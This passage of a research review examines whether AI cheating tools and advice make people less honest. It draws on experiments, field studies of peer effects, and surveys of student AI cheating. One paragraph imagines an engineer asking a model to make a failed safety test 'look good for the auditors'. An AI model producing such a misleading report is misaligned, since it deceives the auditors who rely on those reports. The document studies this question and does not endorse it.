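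This is a reason, though not a strong one, for a company that uses AI to check its staff's safety reports to explain how the checks work. Protte and Mir Djawadi ran only two sessions for each secret-rule condition, and disclosure seems to have encouraged moderate lies. Whether a few extreme lies do more harm than many small exaggerations depends on what the reports are for.

### Advice to cheat

A slogan like "cheat on everything" advises people to be dishonest, and one experiment has tested whether such advice works. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 367 people to write short texts encouraging someone either to report a die roll honestly or to lie about it. They then used some of the texts to train GPT-J, an early language model, to produce similar advice. Other participants read human-written advice, AI-generated advice or none, and reported a private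 die roll for money.

Advice to lie made people less honest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. AI and human advice had similar effects, whether or not people were told which they had received. Labelling AI-written promotion of cheating as AI-generated might therefore do little to weaken its influence.

This result gives more reason to worry about slogans than the experiments on free will did, in which reading a passage barely changed anyone's behaviour. The advice probably had more effect because it concerned the decision readers were about to make, and they acted on it within minutes. An advertisement that appears while a student is looking for help with an essay due that night comes much closer to those conditions than a slogan seen months before an unrelated decision.

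### People still punish

If AI is making dishonesty acceptable, people should start to excuse those who misbehave with its help. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this by having 633 Americans judge people who had either kept £4 for themselves or given £1.60 of it to a charity, sometimes after advice from a person or from GPT-4. The judges could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and each point they spent cost the other person three.

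The judges spent an average of 5.4 points to punish someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.3 points if the person had followed selfish advice, whether it came from a human or an AI, so both kinds of advice counted equally as a partial excuse. Yet the judges held people who followed selfish AI advice more responsible than people who followed the same advice from a human.

People also punish the use of AI when nobody has behaved selfishly. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, January 2026) reports an experiment in which workers counted emojis in five pictures for a £1 bonus. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer. Another 491 people in Britain then decided whether to spend their own money to destroy part of a worker's bonus, although they gained nothing from doing so.

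They destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model, and 36% of the bonus of those who had used it for all five pictures. This suggests that many people think rewards should reflect effort. It was not punishment for cheating, because the workers were allowed to press the button. Destroying 36% of a bonus was also cheap, at about 7p.

Such a norm can make hiding AI use more attractive. Some workers reported their own use, and the punishers saw only the report. Those who admitted using the model every time lost 32% of their bonus, and those who claimed never to have used it lost 12%. A worker who always used it could therefore save about 20p of a £1 bonus by lying. Disapproval of AI helps the makers of tools that conceal it, so a strong norm against using AI is not the same as a strong norm of honesty. The norm against use may also weaken as AI spreads. Punishment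 rose less steeply with a worker's reliance on the model when the punisher regularly used language models, although this is only a correlation.

In another experiment, reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had 1,153 people in Britain rate how appropriate different ways of dividing £10 between two people were. Either one of the two people or a language model acting for that person made the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so they had reason to report what they thought others would say. The ratings therefore measure the injunctive norm, meaning what people generally consider appropriate.

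Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it, and they rated selfish splits less appropriate when a model made them. People do not seem to accept more selfishness from a model acting for a user than from the user. But participants also rated an equal split 0.20 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when a model made it, so some of the difference is probably a dislike of handing such decisions to a machine at all. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated rejecting an unfair offer about as appropriate for a model as for a person. They seem to accept machines that enforce fairness more readily than machines that divide the money.

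### During use and afterwards

All these experiments measured cheating while participants had the program, the machine or the advice in front of them. Suppose someone turns the dial to profit on Monday and reports die rolls unaided on Friday. If she lies more on Friday than she would have otherwise, the effect of Monday's cheating has carried over; if she is just as honest, the dial gave her an excuse but did not change her standards. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to cheat through AI and later measured participants' honesty without it.

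The data from Köbis and colleagues' third study may already allow a crude test of whether delegation quickly makes people less honest. Each participant reported die rolls themselves, instructed a human to report them and instructed a machine to report them, in random order. About a third should therefore have reported for themselves before delegating, and if delegation does quickly make people less honest, they should have lied less than the rest. The comparison would cover only a few minutes and could not separate the effect of instructing a machine from that of instructing a human. When asked what they would prefer in future, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves, including most of those who had cheated. This is some evidence against a quickly formed habit of cheating through machines.

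Even a temporary effect could damage AI oversight if people use AI to write the reports that oversight depends on. An engineer who asks a model to make a failed safety test "look good for the auditors" gives a vague goal, much like someone turning the dial, and may never have to write a false sentence. This could happen without a cheating tool or spillover from another setting. Nobody has tested this, and Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An auditor who can read the engineer's instructions might find the deception more easily than if the engineer had written the report alone.

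The effect of the advertisements is just as untested. In the nearest experiment, *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), people imagined being new at a consulting firm. Each person was randomly assigned to read that colleagues usually asked an AI for advice or that they usually asked a senior analyst. Participants then read which of the two they had consulted themselves, and that the client disliked the result. Consulting the AI led to more regret on average, but the difference was smaller when AI was the norm. This suggests that apparent popularity can make using AI feel safer. But the imagined employee used AI openly, and the experiment measured regret rather than honesty.

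A proper test of cheating tools would need four steps:

1. Over several weeks, show people at random advertisements for a cheating tool, advertisements that present the same software as an assistant, or advertisements for an unrelated product.
2. Within each group, randomly give some people a program that can cheat for them in a paid research task, and others a program that can only report the truth.
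3. Weeks later, have a different research team invite everyone to an apparently unrelated study without AI. It should include a chance to lie for money and a chance to report a mistake at some cost to oneself.
4. Afterwards, ask how many others they think cheat, how many would disapprove, and whether hidden help counts as cheating.

The researchers would have to compare everyone in each group, not just those who took the chance to cheat, because dishonest people are more likely to take it. If 5% of people normally lied in the later task, as in Köbis and colleagues' experiments, reliably detecting a rise to 8% would take about 1,060 people per group. A rise to 15% would take only about 140, so a fairly small study could detect a 10-point aftereffect, one eighth of the 80-point gap between people who reported for themselves and people who used the dial.

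## Field studies of peers, leaders and public signals

Experimenters can pair someone with a dishonest companion for an hour, but it would be hard to do so for four years. To study longer exposure, researchers look for events that changed who people spent time with, or what they believed about others, almost at random. These events have included mergers, audits and elections.

Without such an event, it is hard to tell whether people cheat because their friends do. Dishonest people may seek each other out, or the person being studied may have corrupted the friends.

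### Why cheats think others cheat

Students who believe their classmates cheat tend to cheat more themselves. Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture*, combined 43 estimates of this link, covering 24,181 students, and found an average correlation of 0.37. They call it one of the strongest known correlates of academic cheating. The narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.35 to 0.39, is a poor guide to how much the link varies from place to place, because they had removed 36 of their original 79 estimates as outliers, along with more than two thirds of the original students.

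The bigger problem is that the correlation concerns what students believe about their classmates, which may have little to do with what those classmates do. Students who cheat may assume that others do too, or excuse their own cheating by telling themselves that everyone does it. Either would produce a correlation even if no student had influenced another.

Suppose half of a large class cheats. Cheaters guess on average that 60% of the class cheats, and honest students guess 40%. If individual guesses vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between cheating and belief is 0.37, the same as in the meta-analysis. These numbers are invented, but Le Maux and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment. Even among participants who had no information about others, those who overestimated how much others would lie lied far more themselves.

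Beliefs may still cause some of the cheating. But the correlation can't show how much cheating would rise if an advertisement changed those beliefs.

### Cadets at three military academies

Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, studied graduates of the US Air Force, Army and Naval academies from the classes of 1959 to 2002. All three academies forbid lying, cheating and stealing, and can expel offenders. In anonymous postal surveys, 53% of the 2,060 who replied said they had cheated in high school, and 17% said they had done so at the academy.

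Carrell and colleagues measured how many of a cadet's classmates had cheated in high school, before they met him, to avoid mistaking his effect on them for their effect on him. They also had to rule out that honest applicants had chosen the more honest academy. Most applicants need a nomination from a member of Congress, who can have only five cadets at each academy at a time, so where applicants end up depends partly on which academy has a vacancy that year.

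This is much weaker than random assignment. If chance had sorted the cadets, their own high school cheating would be unrelated to their classmates'. In the full sample the two were clearly related, mainly because of the earliest classes. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between academies and trends over time. "Classmates" was also a loose group that included everyone who graduated from the same academy within the same four years, so the results depend on comparisons among only 33 groups.

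With those adjustments, a ten-point rise in the share of classmates who had cheated in high school raised a cadet's chance of cheating at the academy by about 2 percentage points. Without the adjustment for changes over time, the estimate was 3.4 points.

The researchers then made a stronger assumption, that these classmates mattered only because they went on to cheat at the academy. On that assumption, each additional cadet who cheats leads a = 0.61 to 0.75 others to cheat. Those cadets influence others in turn, and if the process runs its full course, the total is

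1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1/(1 − a).

This gives 2.6 to 3.9 cheats for every one added. Carrell and colleagues round this "social multiplier" to three and treat it as a long-run upper bound. They describe it as three new cheats for each one added, but the formula also counts the original, so about two of the three are new. Given the standard error of the lower estimate, the multiplier could also be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.9.

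The assumption probably makes the multiplier too high, because a cadet who jokes about having cheated in high school can influence others without ever cheating at the academy. Differences in candour between classes could also look like influence, since members of a franker class would admit to more cheating both in high school and at the academy. As a partial check, the researchers compared admitted cheating with honour cases at one academy. The two rose and fell together, with roughly one case for every three cadets who admitted cheating.

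The survey also asked about reporting, which matters more for AI oversight. About 29% of the graduates had tolerated a violation of the honour code and 14% had reported one, and some had done both. At the two academies with less cheating, cadets who knew of suspected cheating were more likely to report it and less likely to let it pass. Carrell and colleagues take this as a sign that a norm of tolerance is what spreads. The causation could also run the other way, if frequent reporting deters cheating.

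Cadets who had cheated in high school were more likely to tolerate cheating by others, but about as likely as other cadets to report it at some point. This is slight evidence against the idea that people who cheat become unwilling to report wrongdoing, though it comes from academies that constantly taught cadets about honour.

### Financial advisers after a merger

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, provide a better test by studying US financial advisers whose firms merged, which gave them new colleagues they hadn't chosen. They measured misconduct by counting customer complaints that were not later dropped from regulators' records. Most of these complaints were about something close to civil fraud.

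Dimmock and colleagues compared branches of the same firm, because badly run firms might choose to merge with each other. In their illustration, one firm buys another, and the merger combines their branches in Atlanta and in Boston. Only the bought firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, so the buyer's Atlanta advisers gain colleagues with a bad record and its Boston advisers don't. Both groups have the same employer and went through the same merger, so if misconduct then rises more in the Atlanta group, the new colleagues are the most likely reason.

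After a merger, advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a record of it. That record dates from before the merger, so the advisers can't have caused it. The effect was about as large for advisers from the buying firm as for those from the firm it bought.

The earlier working paper, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), covers 483 mergers. The researchers also assigned advisers to branches at random 5,000 times, and the results suggested that the real effect was not due to chance. The effect held when they compared only branches of the same firm in the same county. It was stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, and the larger branch influenced the smaller one more than the reverse.

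Only 1.14% of advisers in the working paper's sample committed fraud in a three-year period, so the 37% increase would mean about four extra offenders per thousand advisers.

The study doesn't show whether the advisers came to think that cheating clients was normal or picked up a profitable technique and a way to avoid detection. If they mostly learned technique, dishonesty would spread among people who can use it, and there would be less reason to expect it to spread to incident reports.

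Two of the researchers claim more broadly, in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from colleagues than good behaviour. Isler and Gächter's experiment only weakly supported this idea.

### Exposed officials and copied exams

Cluely's founder is closer to a public figure than to a colleague, and the best field evidence on public figures comes from Mexico. *The Power of Example* (Ajzenman, 2021) tested whether students cheat more after learning that local officials misused public money.

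Mexico's federal auditors examine how some municipalities spend money meant for poor areas. They publish the results each February, about two years after the spending. Secondary students took a national test a few months later. Software searched for pairs of students in the same classroom whose wrong answers were similar enough to suggest copying. Ajzenman compared changes in copying where auditors had exposed misuse with changes elsewhere over the same period.

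The two-year delay separates the effect of corruption from the effect of news about it. Copying rose by about 10%, and only after the audits became public. If bad local conditions had caused both the corruption and the copying, copying should have risen earlier, when officials misspent the money. It was still higher a year after the audits became public, but not two years after, by which time many of the students were new.

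The main estimate in the working paper, Ajzenman (2018), is an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or again roughly four students per thousand, on an average of about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 17% of that average. The American Economic Association's *Trickle down corruption* (2021) reports that the effect was statistically significant only where officials had misused the most money.

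This is the best evidence so far for spillover, because misspending a public fund and copying an exam answer have little in common except dishonesty. Students could not have learned a cheating technique from the auditors' report. They also did not need to conclude that punishment had become less likely, because the schools did not punish copying on this test.

In the working paper, the effect was concentrated in places with more local radio stations and more radios at home. There was no effect among children aged 8 to 11, who presumably paid less attention to politics, or in places where people already thought the ruling party was corrupt. This last result fits the laboratory finding that information about others' dishonesty matters mainly to people who had underestimated it.

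In a separate survey, adults interviewed after the audit results came out were about nine percentage points more likely than similar adults interviewed before to agree that one must cheat to get ahead. Someone can believe that and still disapprove of cheating. But those interviewed afterwards also gave less honest answers to a question about stealing, so some people's own standards may have fallen too.

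The news may instead have made the adults supervising the exams less strict, so students could have copied more without becoming any less honest. This explanation is hard to rule out because the software would record both cases in the same way.

### A court ruling and an abortion backlash

Mass marketing may work mainly by changing what people think others accept, and some public events do that for a whole country at once. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more (a shift in the injunctive norm), but their own attitudes did not change.

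An experiment before the ruling had a different result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, participants read an invented expert opinion that a ruling in favour of gay marriage was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who read that it was likely became more supportive of gay marriage themselves and also thought that others were more supportive.

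Attitudes may also change too slowly for a survey lasting a few months to detect. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. However, attitudes in those states may have been changing faster for other reasons.

A powerful institution's decision can shift people's views of what others believe away from the position it endorses. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that people's estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points after the Court's 2022 ruling against a constitutional right to abortion. They attribute this to heavy coverage of opposition to the ruling. Members of the research team suggest in Behavioral Scientist's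 *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that people may learn more about norms from the public reaction than from the decision.

Nobody varied the coverage at random, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, a provocative advertisement for cheating could strengthen the norm against it. Someone who saw mostly angry replies to Cluely's launch video may have learned that cheating is still unpopular. A cheerful video for an autotyper, with no angry replies under it, would not have that effect.

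### An election and what people do in public

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, measured behaviour as well as opinion. They recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area, where Hillary Clinton won the county in the 2016 election and Donald Trump won the wider metropolitan area. They told a random half about Clinton's victory and the rest about Trump's.

Each person could then earn $1 by letting the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. The researchers promised some participants anonymity and led the others to think that people in their area might see their choice.

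| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Learned that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Learned that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's victory did not make people more willing to donate in private, but it removed their reluctance to do so in public. People who heard the news also estimated that 50% of local voters held anti-immigration views, compared with 43% among those who had not heard it. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that people may have adjusted these estimates to match the choice they had just made. The surveys of students have the same problem.

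In another experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to a person who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won. According to the researchers, this is because an observer can't tell whether such a donor holds the view or is giving in to local pressure.

Using a cheating tool is more like donating in private, because users don't want anyone to find out. On this evidence, a signal that cheating is popular might make people more willing to recommend a tool, or to forgive a friend who uses one, before it made anyone more willing to use one. Those recommendations could still spread the belief that cheating is common. Speaking up, however, is often public. An engineer who objects to a misleading safety report in a meeting has to think about how colleagues will react, so a change in what they seem to accept could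 keep her quiet even if her own standards stay the same.

### How far a start-up resembles a court

An election result shows what millions of people chose, and a Supreme Court ruling carries legal authority. Many Americans took the 2015 ruling as a sign of growing public support, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). A company that sells a cheating tool has no votes or legal authority behind it, and viewers know it profits if they believe that everyone cheats. Its slogan should therefore change each viewer's perception of the norm much less than an election or a ruling would.

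Some of its marketing more closely resembles the sources from which people learn norms. Tankard and Paluck list three, according to the Association for Psychological Science: other people's behaviour, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. A student's undisclosed paid video imitates a peer's behaviour, and a large user count looks like summary information about a group. News that a famous investment firm has backed the company, or that a university has relaxed its rules, might work a little like an institutional signal. Researchers don't seem to have tested any of these for cheating tools.

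Advertisements also have an advantage over rulings because companies can repeat them every day to the people most likely to be interested. The studies of the Court and the election can't show the effect of this repetition.

### Comparing the sizes

The laboratory and field estimates measure different things, but putting them in percentage points allows a rough comparison.

| Study | What changed | Rise in dishonesty |
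|---|---|---|
| Isler and Gächter; Le Maux and colleagues | Everyone observed lies, instead of nobody | 6 to 10 points |
| Carrell and colleagues | All classmates cheated in high school, instead of none | 20 to 34 points |
| Carrell and colleagues | All classmates cheat at the academy, instead of none | 61 to 75 points |
| Dimmock and colleagues | New colleagues have a record of misconduct | About 0.4 points, or 37% |
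| Ajzenman | News that local officials misused funds | About 0.4 points, or 10% |

The academy figures extrapolate beyond the data, since the share of classmates who had cheated in high school ranged only from 26% to 73%. Even so, they are much higher than the laboratory results. The larger laboratory estimate implies a multiplier of only about 1.1, compared with 2.6 to 3.9 for the cadets. With a multiplier of 1.1, a small rise in cheating would lead to little further cheating, but with a multiplier of three it would lead to much more, so early prevention would be very valuable. The cadets' true multiplier is probably below three, given the weaknesses of the survey, but four years of living together could well influence cheating more than seeing a stranger's score on a screen.

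People seem to respond more to misconduct by those close to them. The advisers responded more to colleagues who resembled them, and the cadets, who shared every part of daily life, show the largest effects. News about the Mexican officials, who were distant figures, reached whole towns but had a small effect. However, no field study has compared a close and a distant example of the same misconduct, so other differences between the settings could explain the pattern.

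There is less evidence on repetition. Cadets saw their classmates daily, but Carrell and colleagues did not measure how often anyone saw cheating. In Mexico, copying increased after a single set of revelations, which suggests that repetition isn't necessary. In the working paper, the effect was much stronger the first time auditors exposed a municipality, so repeated bad news may even have less effect.

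Seeing misconduct go unpunished might help it spread, but these three studies can't show how much, because some misconduct went unpunished in every setting. Most cadets who cheated never faced an honour case. The advisers' new colleagues still had jobs despite a record of misconduct. The Mexican students risked no penalty for copying. Researchers would need to compare them with a similar group in which offenders reliably lost their places.

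The adviser study also suggests that cheating tools could affect AI oversight even if their advertising persuades nobody. If hidden help gets more dishonest applicants through job interviews, their colleagues will work beside them for years and may become less honest themselves. The advisers' colleagues had already cheated clients on the job, so the effect would be smaller than the study's 37% if people who cheat in interviews are mostly honest at work. Still, a company that wants truthful safety reports has some reason to care how its staff passed their interviews.

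## Surveys of cheating and attitudes since ChatGPT

If AI had made people much less honest, surveys taken since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 might show it. Most of these surveys cover students, whom researchers had already been asking about cheating for decades. The share of American high school students who admit to cheating has hardly changed, but records of how students work suggest that AI now does a good deal of that work for them.

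### High schools before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common long before chatbots. Sarat (2026), in *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating*, cites a survey of 70,000 US high school students in which 64% admitted cheating on a test and about 95% admitted some form of cheating, including copying homework. The 95% figure could hardly rise even if cheating increased, because almost everyone already admits to it.

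Researchers at Stanford University and Challenge Success, an affiliated non-profit, ask students about specific acts, such as looking at someone else's answers during a test, without using the word "cheating". In *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* (Spector, 2023), Denise Pope of Stanford said that for years 60% to 70% of students had reported at least one such act in the previous month. In 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower.

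Pope, Victor Lee and Sarah Miles report in the education magazine Kappan that a study of the same schools before and after ChatGPT also found no rise in cheating. They give figures for one act, paraphrasing or copying a few sentences without naming the source. In 2019, between 21% and 30.1% of students had done this in the past month, depending on the type of school. In 2023, the range was 24.8% to 31.2%.

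Pope and her co-authors call that difference noise, and they may well be right. But the ends of the range rose by about four points and one point, while news of corrupt officials in Mexico raised copying by only about 0.4 points. An effect as small as the one in Mexico could be present in these schools without anyone noticing.

Chen, Lee and colleagues later checked whether cheating had risen once students had more time to get used to chatbots. For *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), they surveyed 4,354 students at six US high schools about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that the spread of AI had not changed the patterns of academic integrity at schools.

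The total amount of cheating can stay the same while the methods change. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who "Helped" With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares three rounds of surveys, with 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in the fall of 2025. Most kinds of cheating were stable. Students used AI without permission slightly more often, but they worked together less often when told to work alone, and copied each other's homework a little less. Different schools may have taken part each time, so small shifts could reflect who was surveyed.

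If AI is replacing classmates as a source of forbidden help, dishonesty could spread less from student to student. Students who share homework see each other cheat, but classmates won't know that a student cheated alone with a chatbot unless she talks about it. Students would then rely more on rumour and what they see online to judge how common cheating is.

Having AI write an entire paper is still unusual in these surveys. One in ten students reported doing it in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 school years, and the *Kappan* article suggests that a similar share handed in copied or bought papers before AI. In the earlier surveys, the vast majority of students said schools should never allow papers written entirely by AI.

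### A list experiment with 95,000 students

Students may be reluctant to admit cheating even in anonymous surveys. A study published in *Science* in May 2026 therefore used a list experiment, which estimates how common an embarrassing act is without asking anyone to admit to it. The data, from spring 2024, covered 95,513 undergraduates at 20 US research universities.

This example of the method uses invented numbers. Researchers randomly divide students into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have changed my major", and each student says only how many are true. The second group sees those three plus a fourth about submitting AI-generated work. If the first group averages 1.60 and the second averages 1.69, the extra 0.09 must come from the fourth statement, so about 9% of students have submitted AI-generated work. Nobody can tell which students did, because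 an answer of "two" could mean any two statements.

The estimate depends on students answering the harmless items the same way in both groups. The method also doesn't protect a student for whom all four statements are true, since answering "four" reveals that the sensitive one is true. It is much less precise than a direct question that everyone answers honestly. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, an estimate of 9% from 2,000 students has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the direct question. With 95,513 students, the margin falls to about one point. Estimates for a single subject or type of user are much less certain than the overall figure.

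The study estimated that about 9% had cheated with AI. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. The 9% could be a share of all students or only of those who used AI, and the breakdown by frequency is compatible with both. If a third of students never used AI, 9% of users would be only 6% of all students. Daily users may cheat more because they have more opportunities, or because students who want to cheat have a reason to use AI daily, so the gap between daily and monthly users doesn't show that using AI makes people dishonest.

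In *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell, biology education researchers at Arizona State University, criticise the study. Its survey question was about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work, knowing it might not be allowed. They argue that this leaves out using AI to answer multiple-choice questions, which are common in biology courses at large universities. The 5% rate among biology students may therefore reflect the format of biology exams more than the students' honesty.

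They also object that the data were two years old on publication. Chatbots became able to process images midway through the data collection, and models that could reason through harder problems arrived that September. Chan and Brownell conclude that the results are obsolete for current teaching and policy. The data are still useful as a baseline for studying how norms change, provided someone asks the same questions again.

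*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites two other surveys designed to reduce embarrassment, in which 20% to 34% of college students reported using AI to cheat. Differences in wording, timing and the students surveyed could each explain part of the gap, so comparing these figures with the 9% would not show a trend.

### What students' work shows

Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, instead of surveying students. They compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires moving points around on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students had become faster or lazier in general, the time they spent should have fallen on both.

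After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems, or about 27% when compounded over eleven quarters. It fell by 31% in high school courses and 9% in middle school courses, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children presumably have less access to chatbots.

Some teachers allow AI on practice problems, so using it there isn't necessarily cheating. Placement tests give better evidence of cheating, since colleges use them to decide which mathematics course a student may take. On unsupervised placement tests, students' time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems, but it didn't fall on supervised ones.

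Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, again relative to graph problems, rose by 85% on unsupervised tests and fell by 25% on supervised ones. A student who would once have had a 50% chance would end up with about 65% without a supervisor and 43% with one. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 44%. But it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would move the odds in opposite directions on the two kinds of test.

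Grades show a similar trend. The AI news site The Decoder describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. In courses with a lot of writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT launched, and the increase was concentrated in unsupervised homework. Some of those students may have had permission to use AI.

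These findings can be consistent with stable survey results. When students are asked whether they cheated in the past month, their answers show how many students cheated, not how many assignments they cheated on. If 65 of 100 students used to cheat on one assignment a month and now cheat on five, the survey result would still be 65%, despite a fivefold increase in dishonest assignments. Some students may also not consider what they do cheating, even when the question describes a specific act, because pasting from a chatbot doesn't feel like copying from a source.

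The difference matters for AI oversight because more cheating by people who already cheated, though bad for education, doesn't show that honest people have given up on honesty. A fall in the number of people who never cheat would be more direct evidence that the norm is weakening, but the high school surveys don't show such a fall.

### The confessions at Brown

Roberto Serrano, an economist and game theorist at Brown University, found a way to get students to admit to AI use. The case began in March 2026, according to The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026). Brown had recommended remote exams after a shooting on campus, and the average midterm score in Serrano's welfare economics course rose from its usual level of about 65 to 96. He held the final in person and on paper, and the average fell to 48.

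The university had too little evidence against any individual to open a formal investigation. Serrano instead cancelled the midterm, so that admitting to cheating would not mean a zero. He gave the final more weight and added a compulsory essay on the purpose of a university education. Then 53 of the 86 enrolled students (62%) admitted using AI.

The true number may have been higher. If everyone who used AI scored 100 and everyone else averaged the usual 65, the class would have averaged about 87 with 53 students cheating. For the average to reach 96, about 89% of the class would have had to cheat. This calculation is crude, since a remote exam may have been easier for honest students too, for example if they could look at their notes. The low final average isn't conclusive either, because the final may have been harder than usual.

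One class in unusual circumstances can't show a national trend, and this one attracted attention because its numbers were so extreme. But it does show how much a survey could undercount cheating if students fear consequences. It also suggests that many of these students were capable of being honest about their AI use but had hidden it to avoid punishment. By the time they confessed, admitting it had few consequences for them.

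### In Britain, use and approval rise together

British surveys show a clearer increase. Every year the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, asks full-time undergraduates which uses of AI they have tried in assessed work and which they consider acceptable. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the latest results, from 1,054 students polled in December 2025.

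| AI-generated text placed directly in assessed work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who have done it | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Students who call it acceptable | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Each survey had about 1,000 students, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the increases between 2025 and 2026. The comparison with 2024 is weaker because the institute changed its polling company after that year. The 2025 figure for use is also unclear, because a summary of the 2025 report by Freeman (2025) gives 18% and the 2026 report gives 8%. In the later report, 18% seems to be the figure for AI text that students had edited with a digital tool, so the summary may give the figure for the wrong answer.

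The rise in approval is the closest these surveys come to showing that disapproval has weakened. But it measures students' own opinions, not the injunctive norm, and some students may call the practice acceptable because their university now accepts it. Nearly two thirds said that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, and some courses encourage or require its use.

Approval did not rise for every use. The share of students who found it acceptable to have AI explain a concept fell from 66% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, which is odd if students were simply becoming more relaxed about AI. Stephenson and Armstrong warn that they added answer options over the years, which could have changed how many boxes students ticked.

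Peer behaviour was a fairly minor reason for using AI. About 14% of students said other students' use made them more likely to use it, compared with 45% who wanted to save time and 47% who wanted to improve their work. The question covered all AI use, including permitted use. People may also underestimate how much others influence them.

### Why cheating can look more common than it is

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). It found that 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including 34% who said extremely or very often. Another 14% said rarely or never, and 15% were unsure.

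This measures the descriptive norm, but people often quote it as a rate of cheating. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that Pew did not ask teenagers whether they had used chatbots to write essays. The teenagers could all be right even if few students cheat. If 5% of the students in a school of 1,000 cheat with AI once a week, there are 50 cases a week, which students could reasonably describe as "often".

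Several things could lead students to overestimate how common cheating is. They talk more about classmates who cheat than about those who write their own essays. A student who sees a chatbot on a neighbour's screen can't tell whether the teacher allowed it. Even teachers find it hard to say where acceptable use ends, Michael Robb of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026). Some students also follow accounts that post many videos promoting humanizers.

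People may also assume that others behave as they do. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% thought AI cheating happened at least somewhat often. About 54% of all teenagers had used them that way, which implies a figure of roughly 39% among those who hadn't. But users may also know more about what their classmates do.

If teenagers do overestimate how common cheating is, that belief could lead more of them to cheat and so become partly true. In the worked example with thresholds, a false belief that 20% of people cheat raised the real rate from 10% to 20%. Victor Lee wrote in Vox in September 2025 that students who think everyone around them cheats tend to find some kinds of cheating more acceptable, though the belief may not be what makes them more accepting.

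It is also easier to correct an exaggerated belief about cheating than to reverse a real collapse in honesty. Isler and Gächter's experiment suggests that people who overestimate dishonesty become more honest when they learn the truth. A school with little cheating could therefore gain by publishing its figures. In a class like Serrano's, the figures would show that most students had cheated, which might make the honest minority feel foolish. It would be sensible to measure cheating before campaigning on how rare it is.

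### Shame and secrecy

Many students still feel there is something wrong with using AI. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues interviewed 19 computing students at four US universities between July and November 2025. The interviewers were undergraduates, so that participants would not have to discuss the subject with faculty, and they avoided asking directly about shame or guilt.

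Students described closing tabs, dimming their screens and switching windows when a professor walked past. One said she would not use ChatGPT in front of strangers because she judged classmates who used it. Another described a class shaming its teacher for getting ideas from AI. Eight of the 19 students were willing to tell close friends or people who already used AI openly, but hiding AI use from classmates and instructors was common across the group.

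At least in this group, students still disapprove of AI use, though not quite because it is dishonest. Some felt bad about uses that their courses allowed. They were ashamed of seeming lazy or incompetent, and most kept using AI and kept quiet about it. This fits Niszczota and Grützner's finding that disapproval of AI gives people a reason to hide their use of it.

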